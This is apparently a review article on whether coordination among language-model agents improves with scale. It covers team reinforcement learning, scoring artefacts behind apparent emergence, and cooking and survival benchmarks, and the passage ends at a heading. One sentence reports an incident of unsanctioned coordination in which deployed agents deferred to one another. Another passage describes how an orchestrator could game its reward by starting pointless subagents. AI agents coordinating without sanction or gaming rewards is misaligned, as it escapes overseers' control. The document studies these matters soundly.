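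Teams that trained on this shared reward solved 93% of new problems. Teams that learned by imitating successful attempts solved 35%, and teams in which each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list solved 13%. The individually rewarded agents had as much practice with teammates as those with the shared reward. But an agent that sends its number helps only the others, so the individually rewarded agents learned to read before they sent anything, and many eventually stopped sending. With the shared reward, about 80% of teams settled on one broadcast from each agent. The prompt contained an example of a broadcast, but the models saw no demonstrations of successful teamwork.

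In the second task, copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model searched for the exit of a maze. Teams that trained without messages succeeded 19 percentage points less often than teams that could communicate. Individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones here, because any agent could reach the exit itself and benefited from its teammates' reports. The choice of reward mattered most when an agent gained nothing for itself by helping its team.

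Larger teams are harder to coordinate. If an agent has a 0.9 probability of receiving and correctly recording each teammate's number, it collects all of them with probability 0.9³, or 73%, in a team of four. In a team of sixteen, that probability falls to 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. The shared-reward teams were trained with four agents but kept a clear lead over the others at eight and twelve. At sixteen, every method performed poorly.

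Jha and colleagues have shown that training can produce coordination in models that are otherwise poor at it, but not that training is necessary. A much larger model could probably pass four numbers around without it. The researchers also ran each training condition only once, on two tasks.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to run as an organisation, in which one copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight others. The copies share files, post on a message board and learn from a common reward. The researchers then compared the model running as an eight-hire organisation with the same model working alone, and made the same comparison for two models that had not been trained in this setup.

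The trained model did better as an organisation than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, with an average gain of 3.6 points. The other two models each did worse as an organisation on 12 of 16, with average losses of 2.7 points for Nemotron 3 Super and 5.2 for Inkling Small. Nemotron is the better comparison because Nvidia built it from the same base model as the trained one, so neither size nor pretraining can explain the difference. But unfamiliarity with the scaffold might explain it. Zarov and colleagues note that the untrained models may have struggled to learn its tools and rules, which is a different problem from being unable to coordinate.

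More agents also produce more text, and that alone can raise a score. When Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the organisation's gain. Eight agents working separately, with a ninth copy to choose among their answers, came within a point of the organisation on average. Coordination helped most on JobBench, a test of professional work, where the single agent scored 21.4%, eight separate agents 25.2%, the single agent with extra tokens 33.0% and the organisation 37.0%. On Terminal-Bench, a coding test, using a team lowered the score from 48.3% to 41.6%. The main benefit was speed. Zarov and colleagues calculated that the organisation took about a third as long as the single agent with extra tokens.

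So the training made using a team helpful rather than harmful, but most of the improvement in scores came from extra computation. The case for special training is stronger in Jha and colleagues' number task, where an agent cannot work out what its teammate knows, however long it thinks on its own.

### Developers have begun to train for it

In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that developers would train their models to work together, and it expected major announcements within a year or two. Most multi-agent products then relied on long prompts. The prompt behind Anthropic's Claude Research, for example, set out the role of each subagent and how many to start. Epoch AI compared such prompts to "let's think step by step", which people added to their questions until better training made it unnecessary. It also thought that the gains from parallel work were too large for developers to ignore.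 On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Research had outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%, although it used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Moonshot AI trained an orchestrator, the agent that divides up a task and starts subagents to do the parts. Only the orchestrator learned, while the subagents were fixed copies of earlier versions of the model. Moonshot chose this arrangement because it is hard to assign credit within a team. Whether the final answer is right or wrong, it doesn't show which subagents did their jobs.

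The orchestrator's reward had three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the result. The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because it could otherwise learn to do everything itself, a failure that Moonshot calls "serial collapse". But the orchestrator could then collect reward by starting many pointless subagents, so r_finish rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. Moonshot reduced the weights on these two terms, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so by the end only the result counted.

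Moonshot also limited the time a team could take, and counted only the slowest subagent in each parallel group. Suppose the orchestrator spends one step starting three subagents, which then take 10, 12 and 20 steps. This counts as 1 + 20 = 21 steps, although the team has done 43 steps of work. If the orchestrator divides the same work badly and one subagent needs 38 steps, it counts as 39. This gives the orchestrator a reason to split work evenly, but not to add subagents that don't save time.

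Moonshot chose training tasks that were hard to finish one step at a time within the limit, but none of the prompts told the model to work in parallel. Moonshot directly rewarded K2.5 for dividing up work, though a user who sees it do this without being asked might well think the ability came with scale. K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, and its developer still saw a need for a special reward to make it delegate, which is some evidence for Hu and colleagues' side. This evidence is limited because the report does not measure how well the model delegated before this training.

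Moonshot has continued to use this approach. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists up to 100 subagents for K2.5 and up to 300 for its successor, K2.6. Kimi's product page *Agent Swarm* now offers the feature with a K3 model and attributes it to the same training method.

Other companies have disclosed less. Among the industrial systems in the May 2026 survey, K2.5 was the only one whose developer openly described reinforcement learning for the orchestrator. OpenAI lets developers use its models from GPT-5.6 onwards as a root agent that starts and coordinates subagents, but this feature doesn't reveal how OpenAI trained the models. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 is better at delegating to subagents, and lists the model's training data and methods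 as undisclosed.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson wrote that public information on leading developers showed only subagent training, in which a model learns to work under an orchestrator. OpenAI believes this training played an important part in making its agents defer to one another during an incident of unsanctioned coordination. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains its models in a similar way, but nobody has confirmed this.

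### Why deployed models no longer show what scale does

When a new, larger model coordinates better, the possibility that it was trained in teams gives outsiders one more reason to doubt that size is the cause. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that models better at carrying out tasks "are not necessarily more coordinated", and those that do coordinate well may have learned to do so from general training or from practice in teams.

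Separating the effect of scale from that of team training would require comparing models of several sizes before and after team training. Zarov and colleagues make this comparison at one size, where their organisations' average score rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Some of that rise may come from better individual work, since the same training also teaches the model to do the tasks themselves.

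A developer might also teach a model teamwork unintentionally. Anthropic trained Opus 5 partly on data generated by other models, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. If such data include transcripts of models trained in teams, a new model could learn to delegate by imitation, even if its developer never rewarded delegation. No one has published an estimate of how much this matters.

The older open-weight models that Hu and colleagues tested are less likely to have had any of this training, which makes them better evidence about scale. But they are far weaker than the models that Chirra and colleagues used, so their results cannot show whether more capable models would coordinate without this training. A developer could find out by withholding team training from a frontier model, but it would have little commercial reason to do so.

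Hu and colleagues want developers to train models with a varied population of partners, because a single partner cannot represent the range of goals and strategies that a model will meet. The public methods use a narrower range of partners. Jha and colleagues and Zarov and colleagues train copies of one model together, and Moonshot trains an orchestrator with subagents from its own model line. Such training could easily explain why a deployed model delegates well to its own copies, which casts doubt on crediting that result to scale alone. It is a less convincing explanation for success with an unfamiliar partner.

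## The view that prompts and scoring create the apparent emergence

In the third view, much of the apparent emergence comes from how researchers run and score their tests. The argument is that identical copies of a model can agree without coordinating, that some scores make steady improvement look sudden, and that some prompts contain the plan the agents seem to have worked out.

### How a score can create a jump

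Suppose two agents must complete ten steps to cook a dish, and a single mistake ruins it. If they get each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, they finish the dish with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Finished dishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

If each row is a larger model, the number of correct steps increases with size, but the share of finished dishes stays near zero for the first two models and then rises sharply. Someone who saw only the last column might think the third model had acquired an ability the second lacked.

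Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported emergent abilities came from how answers were scored. A model's loss per token tends to fall smoothly as its parameters increase. Since the loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability of the right token, p rises smoothly too. The chance of getting all n tokens of an answer right is about pⁿ, which can climb steeply when n is large, while the expected number of wrong tokens is about n(1 − p), which falls smoothly. They acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not really independent, as pⁿ assumes, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

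"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this view on GPT-3's arithmetic, the standard example of emergence, using four models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When an answer counted only if every digit was right, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. Scoring the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct removed the jump. A larger set of test questions also showed that even the smallest model did better than chance.

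A small test can miss rare successes. A pair of agents that finishes 0.1% of its dishes has a 95% chance of finishing none in 50 attempts. Even at 3%, the chance of finishing none is about one in five. A score of zero in a test of this size therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Over 92% of the abilities that Wei labelled emergent there appeared under one of two scores. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full marks if the model rates the right option above the rest and zero otherwise. They also produced "emergence" in image networks whose errors shrank smoothly with size, by counting only the images that a network reproduced with an error below a cut-off they chose.

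All-or-nothing scores can also hide progress. Suppose the probability a model assigns to the right move in a multiple-choice question rises from 20% to 45%, while a wrong move stays at 50%. The model still gets zero because the wrong move remains its top choice. The planning questions that Hu and colleagues used are multiple choice, so the nearly flat scores they found around 8 billion parameters might hide some improvement. People who doubt that coordination comes with scale therefore also have reason to check the scoring.

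### Replies to the argument

According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists objected that this does not fully dispel the idea of emergence. One objection is that someone who needs a finished dish benefits greatly when the success rate rises from 3% to 35%, regardless of how the accuracy of each step changed. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly points out that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task. Getting nine digits of a ten-digit bank account number right, for example, does not help someone trying to make a payment.

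Schaeffer and colleagues can accept all of this. They say that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that the best scoring method arguably depends on what people want. They dispute the idea that the jumps are unpredictable. If researchers measure p in small models and extrapolate it, they can forecast p¹⁰ for a larger one. A jump that can be forecast this way is not emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, but it may still matter a great deal to users.

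Other critics found jumps that remain even with graded scores. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives several examples, including modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total change in a score by the typical change between neighbouring sizes. For example, four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 8.5 (85 ÷ 10), which is below the cut-off for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

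*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at successive points in training on two large exam-style benchmarks. Performance began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This held for accuracy and for two continuous scores based on the probabilities the models gave to the answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also found abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once.

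*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a different explanation for some jumps. It compared models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Their results on addition fell into separate clusters, with little in between, even under a continuous score. So a jump between two sizes may be partly luck, if the larger model happened to land in the better cluster. Studies of coordination usually test only one trained model of each size, so they could mistake this luck for an effect of scale.

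None of these four works is about teamwork, so they show only that real jumps are possible. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergence as contested. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument seems strong enough to show that an all-or-nothing score alone can't establish a threshold, though a threshold will sometimes remain under a graded score.

### Two scores for one kitchen

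Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Collab-Overcooked*, measured both finished dishes and partial progress in a cooking game, so the argument can be checked on a task that requires teamwork. They divided the kitchen between two agents. Alice, the assistant, has the ingredients, clean dishes, a chopping board and a blender. Bob, the chef, has the pot, the oven and the place where finished orders go. The agents can pass things only by leaving them on a shared counter, and only Bob has the recipe. To make baked pumpkin soup, Bob has to ask Alice to fetch a pumpkin, slice it and put it on the counter before he can bake and boil it.

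The game has 30 dishes, five at each of six difficulty levels. The easiest dishes require at least two collaborative actions, which one agent has to take on the other's behalf, and the hardest require 17. Each model controlled both agents and attempted every dish ten times, giving 50 attempts per level.

The success rate is the share of attempts in which the pair delivers the right dish within 1.5 times the shortest possible time. The progress score compares each agent's actions with a reference list of the actions needed:

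score = (1 + β²) × D ÷ (m + β² × n), with β = 0.95

Here m is the number of actions on the list, n is the number the agent took, and D is the number of listed actions it completed in order, starting with the first. Suppose the list has five actions and the agent takes five, but it picks up an egg at the fourth step when it should have picked up the chopped tofu. D is then 3 and the score is 0.6. Putting the egg on the counter doesn't raise the score, even though "put it on the counter" is the fifth action on the list. Unnecessary actions raise n and lower the score. The pair's progress score is the average of the two agents' scores.

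The table shows the results for the four Qwen2.5 models, in percent.

| Parameters | Level 1 success | Level 1 progress | Level 2 success | Level 2 progress | Level 6 success | Level 6 progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 8 | 45 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| 14 billion | 32 | 50 | 4 | 27 | 0 | 14 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73 | 44 | 62 | 0 | 19 |
| 72 billion | 78 | 77 | 64 | 68 | 0 | 18 |

The progress scores don't support the "clear emergent scaling threshold" that Sun and colleagues saw near 8 billion parameters. They noted that models of that size or smaller struggled even with simple dishes, while larger ones did much better. But on the easiest dishes, the 7-billion model scored 45% on progress, and doubling its size added only 5 points. A model that often gets through much of a recipe has some of the ability, even if it rarely finishes the dish.

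However, the progress score does not produce a smooth curve either. Progress rises most between 14 and 32 billion parameters, by 23 points at level 1 and 35 at level 2. The success rate also rises fastest there, so something may really change between those sizes. Part of the rise in progress could come from the scoring, which is stricter than a count of correct actions because an agent that skips an action on the list gets no credit for later ones until it goes back. A success rate of 64% from 50 attempts has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. To tell a threshold from a steep but ordinary improvement, researchers would need to test several sizes between 14 and 32 billion, with more than one training run of each.

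Every Qwen model has a success rate of zero on the hardest dishes, and Sun and colleagues concluded that scaling fails to improve performance on complex tasks. However, progress through the recipe roughly quadrupled between 7 and 32 billion parameters. It then stopped rising, as it also did at levels 4 and 5, and a score of 18% is far from a finished dish. Five pairs of human volunteers, given the same information, finished nearly all their dishes at every level.

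The deadline is another scoring choice. When Sun and colleagues allowed only the shortest possible time, even GPT-4o, their best model, failed most of its dishes. With the standard deadline, it finished 94% of the easiest ones. A stricter limit would therefore have moved any apparent threshold towards larger models without any change in the models themselves.

### Why long recipes fail

Compounding errors do not fully explain the zeros. The 72-billion-parameter model finished 78% of the easiest dishes, which need two collaborative actions, so it got each action right about 88% of the time (√0.78). At that accuracy, it would have finished about 12% of the hardest dishes (0.88¹⁷), and the chance of no successes in 50 attempts would have been about 0.2%. The estimate is rough because it ignores the actions Bob takes for himself, but accuracy per action almost certainly falls as recipes get longer.

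Sun and colleagues found the same thing when they tested individual actions. They took situations from level 3 dishes and asked four models for the next collaborative action. The models did well on the first action and worse on later ones. Rewriting the recipe so that each line contained one action helped, but accuracy still declined on later actions. When the researchers moved a later action to the top of the recipe, most of the decline disappeared. GPT-4o and a large LLaMA model were losing their place in the recipe, often asking for things too early or asking again for something Alice had already done.

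An agent also has to keep its place in a list when it works alone, so some of the apparent failure to coordinate in this game may be a general weakness with long tasks. Newer models have largely overcome that weakness elsewhere, and models released in 2026 may not collapse at the same level.

### Instructions that supply the plan

Prompts can influence a result as much as scoring can. Some researchers think that apparent emergence comes mostly from a model's ability to use what is in its prompt. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes Lu and colleagues, who attributed such abilities to learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language together. In a two-agent game, the prompt can contain much of what the agents need to coordinate.

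Sun and colleagues' prompts run to about 2,000 tokens. The chef's prompt tells it that it cannot complete the order alone, instructs it to ask the assistant for ingredients, and recommends working in parallel. The prompt also includes a special command for requests and a list of what each agent can do. If an agent attempts something impossible, the game returns an error message and lets it try again. The chef still has to work out what to ask for and when, but the prompt and kitchen layout already determine who does what. Khatua and colleagues complain that much existing research similarly avoids the problem of coordination by adding scaffolds or imposing strict workflows.

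*The Influence of Scaffolds on Coordination Scaling Laws in LLM Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested how much these instructions matter, using the same game and models of varying sizes. Performance rose with model size in both self-play and cross-play when the scaffold explained how to collaborate. Without that explanation, the models struggled to find effective ways to work together and the trend did not hold.

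Larger models seem to get better at following a plan for working together but not at inventing one. Sun and colleagues' results fit this interpretation. The researchers scored separately how often an agent made a useful request and how often it responded usefully to one. Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding, which the researchers attribute to training in following instructions. In one exchange between two agents, Bob forgot to ask Alice to put the pumpkin on the chopping board before cutting it, and Alice added the missing step. Bob's plan was nearly right, and fixing it was easier than coming up with one.

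Another possible explanation is that the game became too hard for models of every size. If removing the instructions lowers accuracy per step from 0.9 to 0.6 for a large model and from 0.7 to 0.4 for a small one, the large model keeps its lead of 0.2 per step. But over ten steps their success rates are 0.6% and 0.01%, and both would look like zero in a test of ordinary size. So a trend can vanish from the success rate while larger models still plan better. Comparing progress scores with and without the instructions would help distinguish the two explanations.

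### Evidence from newer models

In *DuoCook*, Jiao, Regmi and colleagues (2026) shortened the prompt in a similar game and tested much newer models. One model controls both cooks, deciding for each in a separate call, and navigates the kitchen using images. The full prompt has about 3,600 words. The short version has about 440 and keeps the recipes, the scoring and the names of the available actions, but omits the equipment descriptions, the strategy advice and the information about what the other cook is doing.

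With the short prompt, GPT-6 Astra completed 21 of 80 orders instead of 31, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 3 instead of 10. The other three models' results hardly changed. Astra's lead over the second-best model, Muse Spark 1.3, shrank from 12 orders to 2, so most of the difference between them depended on the prompt.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Each model played each of the 20 kitchens only once per prompt, and neither drop was statistically significant. Astra and Gemini also chose the wrong location or an impossible action more often with the short prompt, so they may have lost orders because they understood the kitchen less well. The two models that lost the most were the strongest and the weakest, so the results don't suggest that capable models need less help or make better use of it.

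Rankings also depend on how a model plays. When Chirra and colleagues had models write programs for Overcooked, Claude Opus 5 slightly outscored Astra in the simple test-time kitchen. In the main *DuoCook* test, where models had the full prompt and a shared notebook, Opus 5 completed 7 orders and Astra 28. Opus 5 was playing a different version of the game, from images and one decision at a time, at a low setting for reasoning effort; it had not become worse at cooperating.

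Some researchers deal with this by giving every model the same prompt. *AgentWorld* (2026), a test of long collaborative tasks, does so to compare the models fairly, and it reports partial as well as full success. Using one prompt removes an obvious source of bias, but a ranking under one prompt may not hold under another. In *DuoCook*, Astra completed ten fewer orders when a prompt was shortened, while Muse Spark completed no fewer. Rankings can also change with the difficulty of the tasks. In *AgentWorld*, Gemini 3 Flash led Claude Haiku 4.5 by 52% to 45% on the original tasks and trailed it by 24% to 26% on a harder set.

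The self-play experiment by Chirra and colleagues is the best evidence that models can invent a plan. The models received the rules of the game but had to devise their own division of labour and signalling system, and more capable models scored higher. The ability to invent a way to work together evidently improves with general capability, at least when a model can test and revise its plan beforehand. The agents in *Collab-Overcooked* had to plan while playing, and they ran on much weaker models. The breakdown in the scaffold study probably reflects what those models could manage under those conditions, and is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

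## Whether models that do better alone also coordinate better

If individual ability carries over to teamwork, the models that are best at ordinary tasks should also make the best teams. Comparing scores from separate tests is a poor way to check this, because the scores can differ for reasons unrelated to teamwork, such as the prompt or the scoring method. Hu and colleagues' comparison had this weakness. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) avoids it by introducing Alem, a game that scores the same team separately on individual and joint tasks.

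### Two scores in one game

Three agents (a warrior, a forager and a miner) try to survive in a world with nine levels. They gather wood and stone, make tools, find food and water, and fight monsters. A game ends after 10,000 steps or when all three die. At each step, a model reads a description of what its agent can see and chooses one action. It can also send its teammates a message and write itself a private note.

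Some tasks involve more than one agent. In a simultaneous task, two or three agents must stand on different sides of the same target, such as a tree or a seam of iron, and act in the same step. Some of these tasks always fail if an agent tries them alone, while others only give a bonus for working together. In a handover, one agent starts a task and another must finish it within a time limit. The game creates a new map and new joint tasks for each episode, so a model can't rely on a memorised layout.

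The difficulty setting changes how hard the joint tasks are to carry out but not how many there are. On Easy, the second agent has 9 to 17 steps to finish a handover, and an agent doing another role's work succeeds 70% of the time. On Hard, the second agent has only 3 to 6 steps, and the success rate for doing another role's work falls to 10%.

Each achievement earns its reward once per game, no matter which agent unlocks it. Base achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe, are worth 217 points in total, and coordination achievements are worth 159. Tessera and colleagues report each score as a percentage of its maximum, so a team with 13.8% of the base reward and 17.5% of the coordination reward has about 58 of the 376 available points, or 15.4%.

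The base score mainly reflects individual skill, because one agent can unlock most of the base achievements by itself. It is an imperfect measure of how well a model does alone, since the model's agent still has teammates and may spend time on joint tasks.

### One strong model that coordinates poorly

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 models, each in a team of three copies of itself, without training them on the game. Commercial models played 10 games at each difficulty and open-weight models played 20. The table shows the results on Hard, in percent. If a model's name ends in "A" and a number, it uses only that many billion of its parameters for each token.

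| Team | Base | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 1.4 | 4.2 |
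| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Agents trained on the game for 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 |

GPT-5.4 came within 2 points of Gemini on base tasks but 13 points behind it on coordination. It also coordinated worse than Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which is almost certainly a much smaller model, even though more than a third of Gemma's attempts to choose an action were invalid. Their 95% intervals do not overlap (2.0 to 6.6 for GPT-5.4 and 7.7 to 11.3 for Gemma). Tessera and colleagues conclude that being good at individual tasks does not imply being good at coordination.

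GPT-5.4 is an exception, though. Across all 13 models, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.71, and without GPT-5.4 it rises to 0.94. Leaving out Gemini as well gives 0.85, so the pattern doesn't depend on one strong model. Part of the link is built into the game, because an agent that can't make a stone pickaxe can't help anyone mine iron. Individual ability therefore predicts coordination fairly well in Alem, but the prediction can be badly wrong for a particular model.

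*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), however, reports that capability did not predict cooperation across eight models in a simple game, and OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%. Agents in the game lose nothing by helping a teammate and are instructed to help. The game has no strategic complexity, so the low score is unlikely to come from difficulty working out a joint strategy. A model may be able to coordinate and still not give its teammates what they need.

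### Size and the low scores

Larger open-weight models did not consistently coordinate better. Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored slightly higher on coordination than Gemma-4-31B, and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, an older model, did worse than every Qwen model. The Qwen3.5 scores seem to follow size more closely when only the parameters in use are counted, with models using 3, 9, 10 and 27 billion scoring 5.3, 5.0, 8.3 and 8.1. The same count doesn't explain the Gemma scores, since two models that each use about 4 billion scored 3.2 and 9.5. Still, the smallest Gemma and LLaMA models did worst in their families, so size probably matters to some extent.

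A newer generation did not always improve coordination either. From Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.6, the 35-billion-parameter model improved on both base tasks and coordination. The 27-billion-parameter model improved from 5.1 to 7.5 on base tasks, but its coordination score went from 8.1 to 7.2, a change well within the margin of error.

The low percentages throughout don't mean that every team coordinated badly. Tessera and colleagues wrote a program that could see the entire map and control all three agents, and it earned only 17.0% of the coordination reward on Hard. Three of the researchers played one Hard game themselves and had earned 18.9% when they stopped after 455 steps. Gemini did about as well as either, although the researchers would probably have scored more had they continued. The agents trained with reinforcement learning had earned only 5.6% after 100 million steps, so they needed more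 than that to match Gemini, which had no practice.

Most of the other models struggled. The average total score stayed at about 6% on Easy, Medium and Hard, probably because most teams rarely got far enough for a narrower handover window to matter. On simultaneous tasks that an agent cannot do alone, Gemini earned 18% of the available reward and no other language model earned more than 9%.

### Messages, notes and reasoning

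Tessera and colleagues removed parts of the scaffold from the best commercial model, Gemini, and the best open-weight model, Gemma, to see what the scores depend on. They could turn reasoning off for Gemma, but could only reduce it to the lowest setting for Gemini.

| Hard setting | Gemini 3.1 Pro, base | Gemini 3.1 Pro, coordination | Gemma-4-31B, base | Gemma-4-31B, coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
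| Full scaffold | 13.8 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| No messages | 11.6 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 3.8 |
| No private notes | 13.6 | 13.1 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Less or no reasoning | 10.3 | 9.7 | 4.6 | 5.5 |

Messages matter most to coordination. Without them, Gemini lost more than two thirds of its coordination score but only about a sixth of its base score, which suggests the two scores measure partly different things. In one game, a Gemini agent proposed that all three chop the same tree, told each teammate which side to stand on, and asked them to wait until everyone was ready. Timing came up in 36% of Gemini's messages and 22% of Gemma's. However, another Gemini model classified the messages, and nobody checked its labels against human ones.

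Private notes helped Gemini, which used them to plan its next few turns. Gemma mostly wrote down its position and condition, which it would receive again at the next step anyway, and removing its notes made little difference to coordination.

Reasoning improved both scores for both models. This supports the view that general capability helps with coordination, since thinking ahead is useful both for making a pickaxe and for meeting a teammate at a tree. But a model can reason well and still say too little to its teammates. That might explain GPT-5.4's result, although Tessera and colleagues did not run these tests on it.

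### How much the instructions contribute

Tessera and colleagues also varied how much information they gave Gemma-4-31B on Hard. With a guide to survival, tools and roles, but no explanation of joint actions, it earned 10.1% of the base reward and 0.7% of the coordination reward. When they added the rules for joint actions and cues during play, such as how many agents a nearby target needs, its share of the coordination reward rose to 8.8% and its share of the base reward fell to 7.3%.

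Gemma could send messages in every version, so being able to talk was not enough. It may not have known which tasks were joint ones, in which case 0.7% is weak evidence of how well it can coordinate on a task it understands. The main results show how well models carry out joint tasks that the game points out to them, but not whether they would discover those tasks themselves. The fall in the base score also suggests that joint and solo work compete for time, so GPT-5.4's high base score may partly reflect a preference for working alone.

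### Teams of different models

Tessera and colleagues also tested six mixed teams on Hard. They compared each team's scores with the average scores of its three models when playing with copies of themselves. Every mixed team scored lower on coordination, by 3.3 points on average, but five scored higher on base tasks.

Weak partners could cause some of this drop even without any mismatch between the models. Suppose a joint task succeeds only if all three agents do their part, with probabilities a, b and c. The mixed team succeeds with probability abc, while teams of copies succeed with probabilities a³, b³ and c³. If a, b and c differ, abc is always below the average of a³, b³ and c³. For Gemini with the two larger Gemma models, this would lower the expected score from 11.9 to about 11.4, but the team scored 5.0 with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 with Gemini as the miner. Differences in how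 the models communicate or plan are a plausible cause of the rest of the drop, which is most of it. The size of the drop is uncertain because most of these teams played only 10 games.

The small number of games also makes the main comparison less certain. GPT-5.4's base score has an interval of 8.0 to 15.3, so its individual skill could be well below Gemini's or slightly above it. All the models used the same scaffold, which showed them the last eight turns and limited each reply to 8,192 tokens. Another scaffold might have suited GPT-5.4 better. The researchers tested no Claude models.

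The results are also getting old. Even in the revised version of November 2026, the newest commercial models are Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, and GPT-5.4, from March. Later models such as GPT-6 Astra may have closed or widened the gap between individual and joint work.

### When a team beats a single agent

Even a team that coordinates well can be a bad way to do a job. Gemma-4-31B earned 12.8% of the base reward when it played Alem's world alone. Three copies in the same world, with no special roles or joint tasks, earned 11.4%, even though any of them could unlock an achievement for the whole team. The difference is within the margin of error, but adding two agents clearly brought no large gain.

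Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, studied when extra agents are worth having. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without checking them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator gives out the work and checks the results.
- Members of a decentralised team debate with one another until they agree.
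- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets members talk directly.

The researchers tested 260 combinations, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with the same prompts, tools and computing budgets. The table shows average success rates, with the best of the four team types for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Type of best team |
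|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | Decentralised |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | Independent |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | Centralised |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 51.1% | Hybrid |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | Decentralised |

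Finance tasks divide naturally, since one agent can read company filings while another looks for news, but most PlanCraft tasks do not. To make a wall from diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another. Only the third agent did any necessary work.

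Communication between agents also used up the token budget. A single agent took about 7 turns per task and a hybrid team about 44, so with an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt, the single agent had about 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid team about 110. Giving each method the same token budget is a fair way to compare them, but people often use teams because they want to put more computation into a problem.

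### The point at which extra agents stop helping

Kim and colleagues found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. In their fitted equation, the effect of team size, measured on a logarithmic scale, is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236z

where z is the single agent's score in standard deviations above the average. The effect is positive when the single agent does badly and reaches zero at z = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

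The exact figure is uncertain. The 0.236 term was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the similarity of results from the same benchmark, and they had only six benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases (94%), but the researchers had fitted the equation partly to data from those two benchmarks. WorkBench is an exception, since decentralised teams still helped a little at 62.9%. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle.

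They also studied how mistakes spread, using the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. With a single agent counting as 1, the figure was 4.4 for centralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid, 7.8 for decentralised and 17.2 for independent. Agents in an independent team don't see each other's mistakes before their answers are combined, whereas an orchestrator has a chance to catch them. The effect on task success was smaller than these figures suggest. Independent teams succeeded on 37.0% of tasks overall and single agents on 46.6%, so independent teams failed about 18% more often.

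Error-prone teams lost more on tasks where the single agent already did well, and this result held up when the researchers allowed for similarity within benchmarks. A likely reason is that the single agent had more right answers on these tasks that a team could get wrong.

### Why a shrinking advantage is not worse coordination

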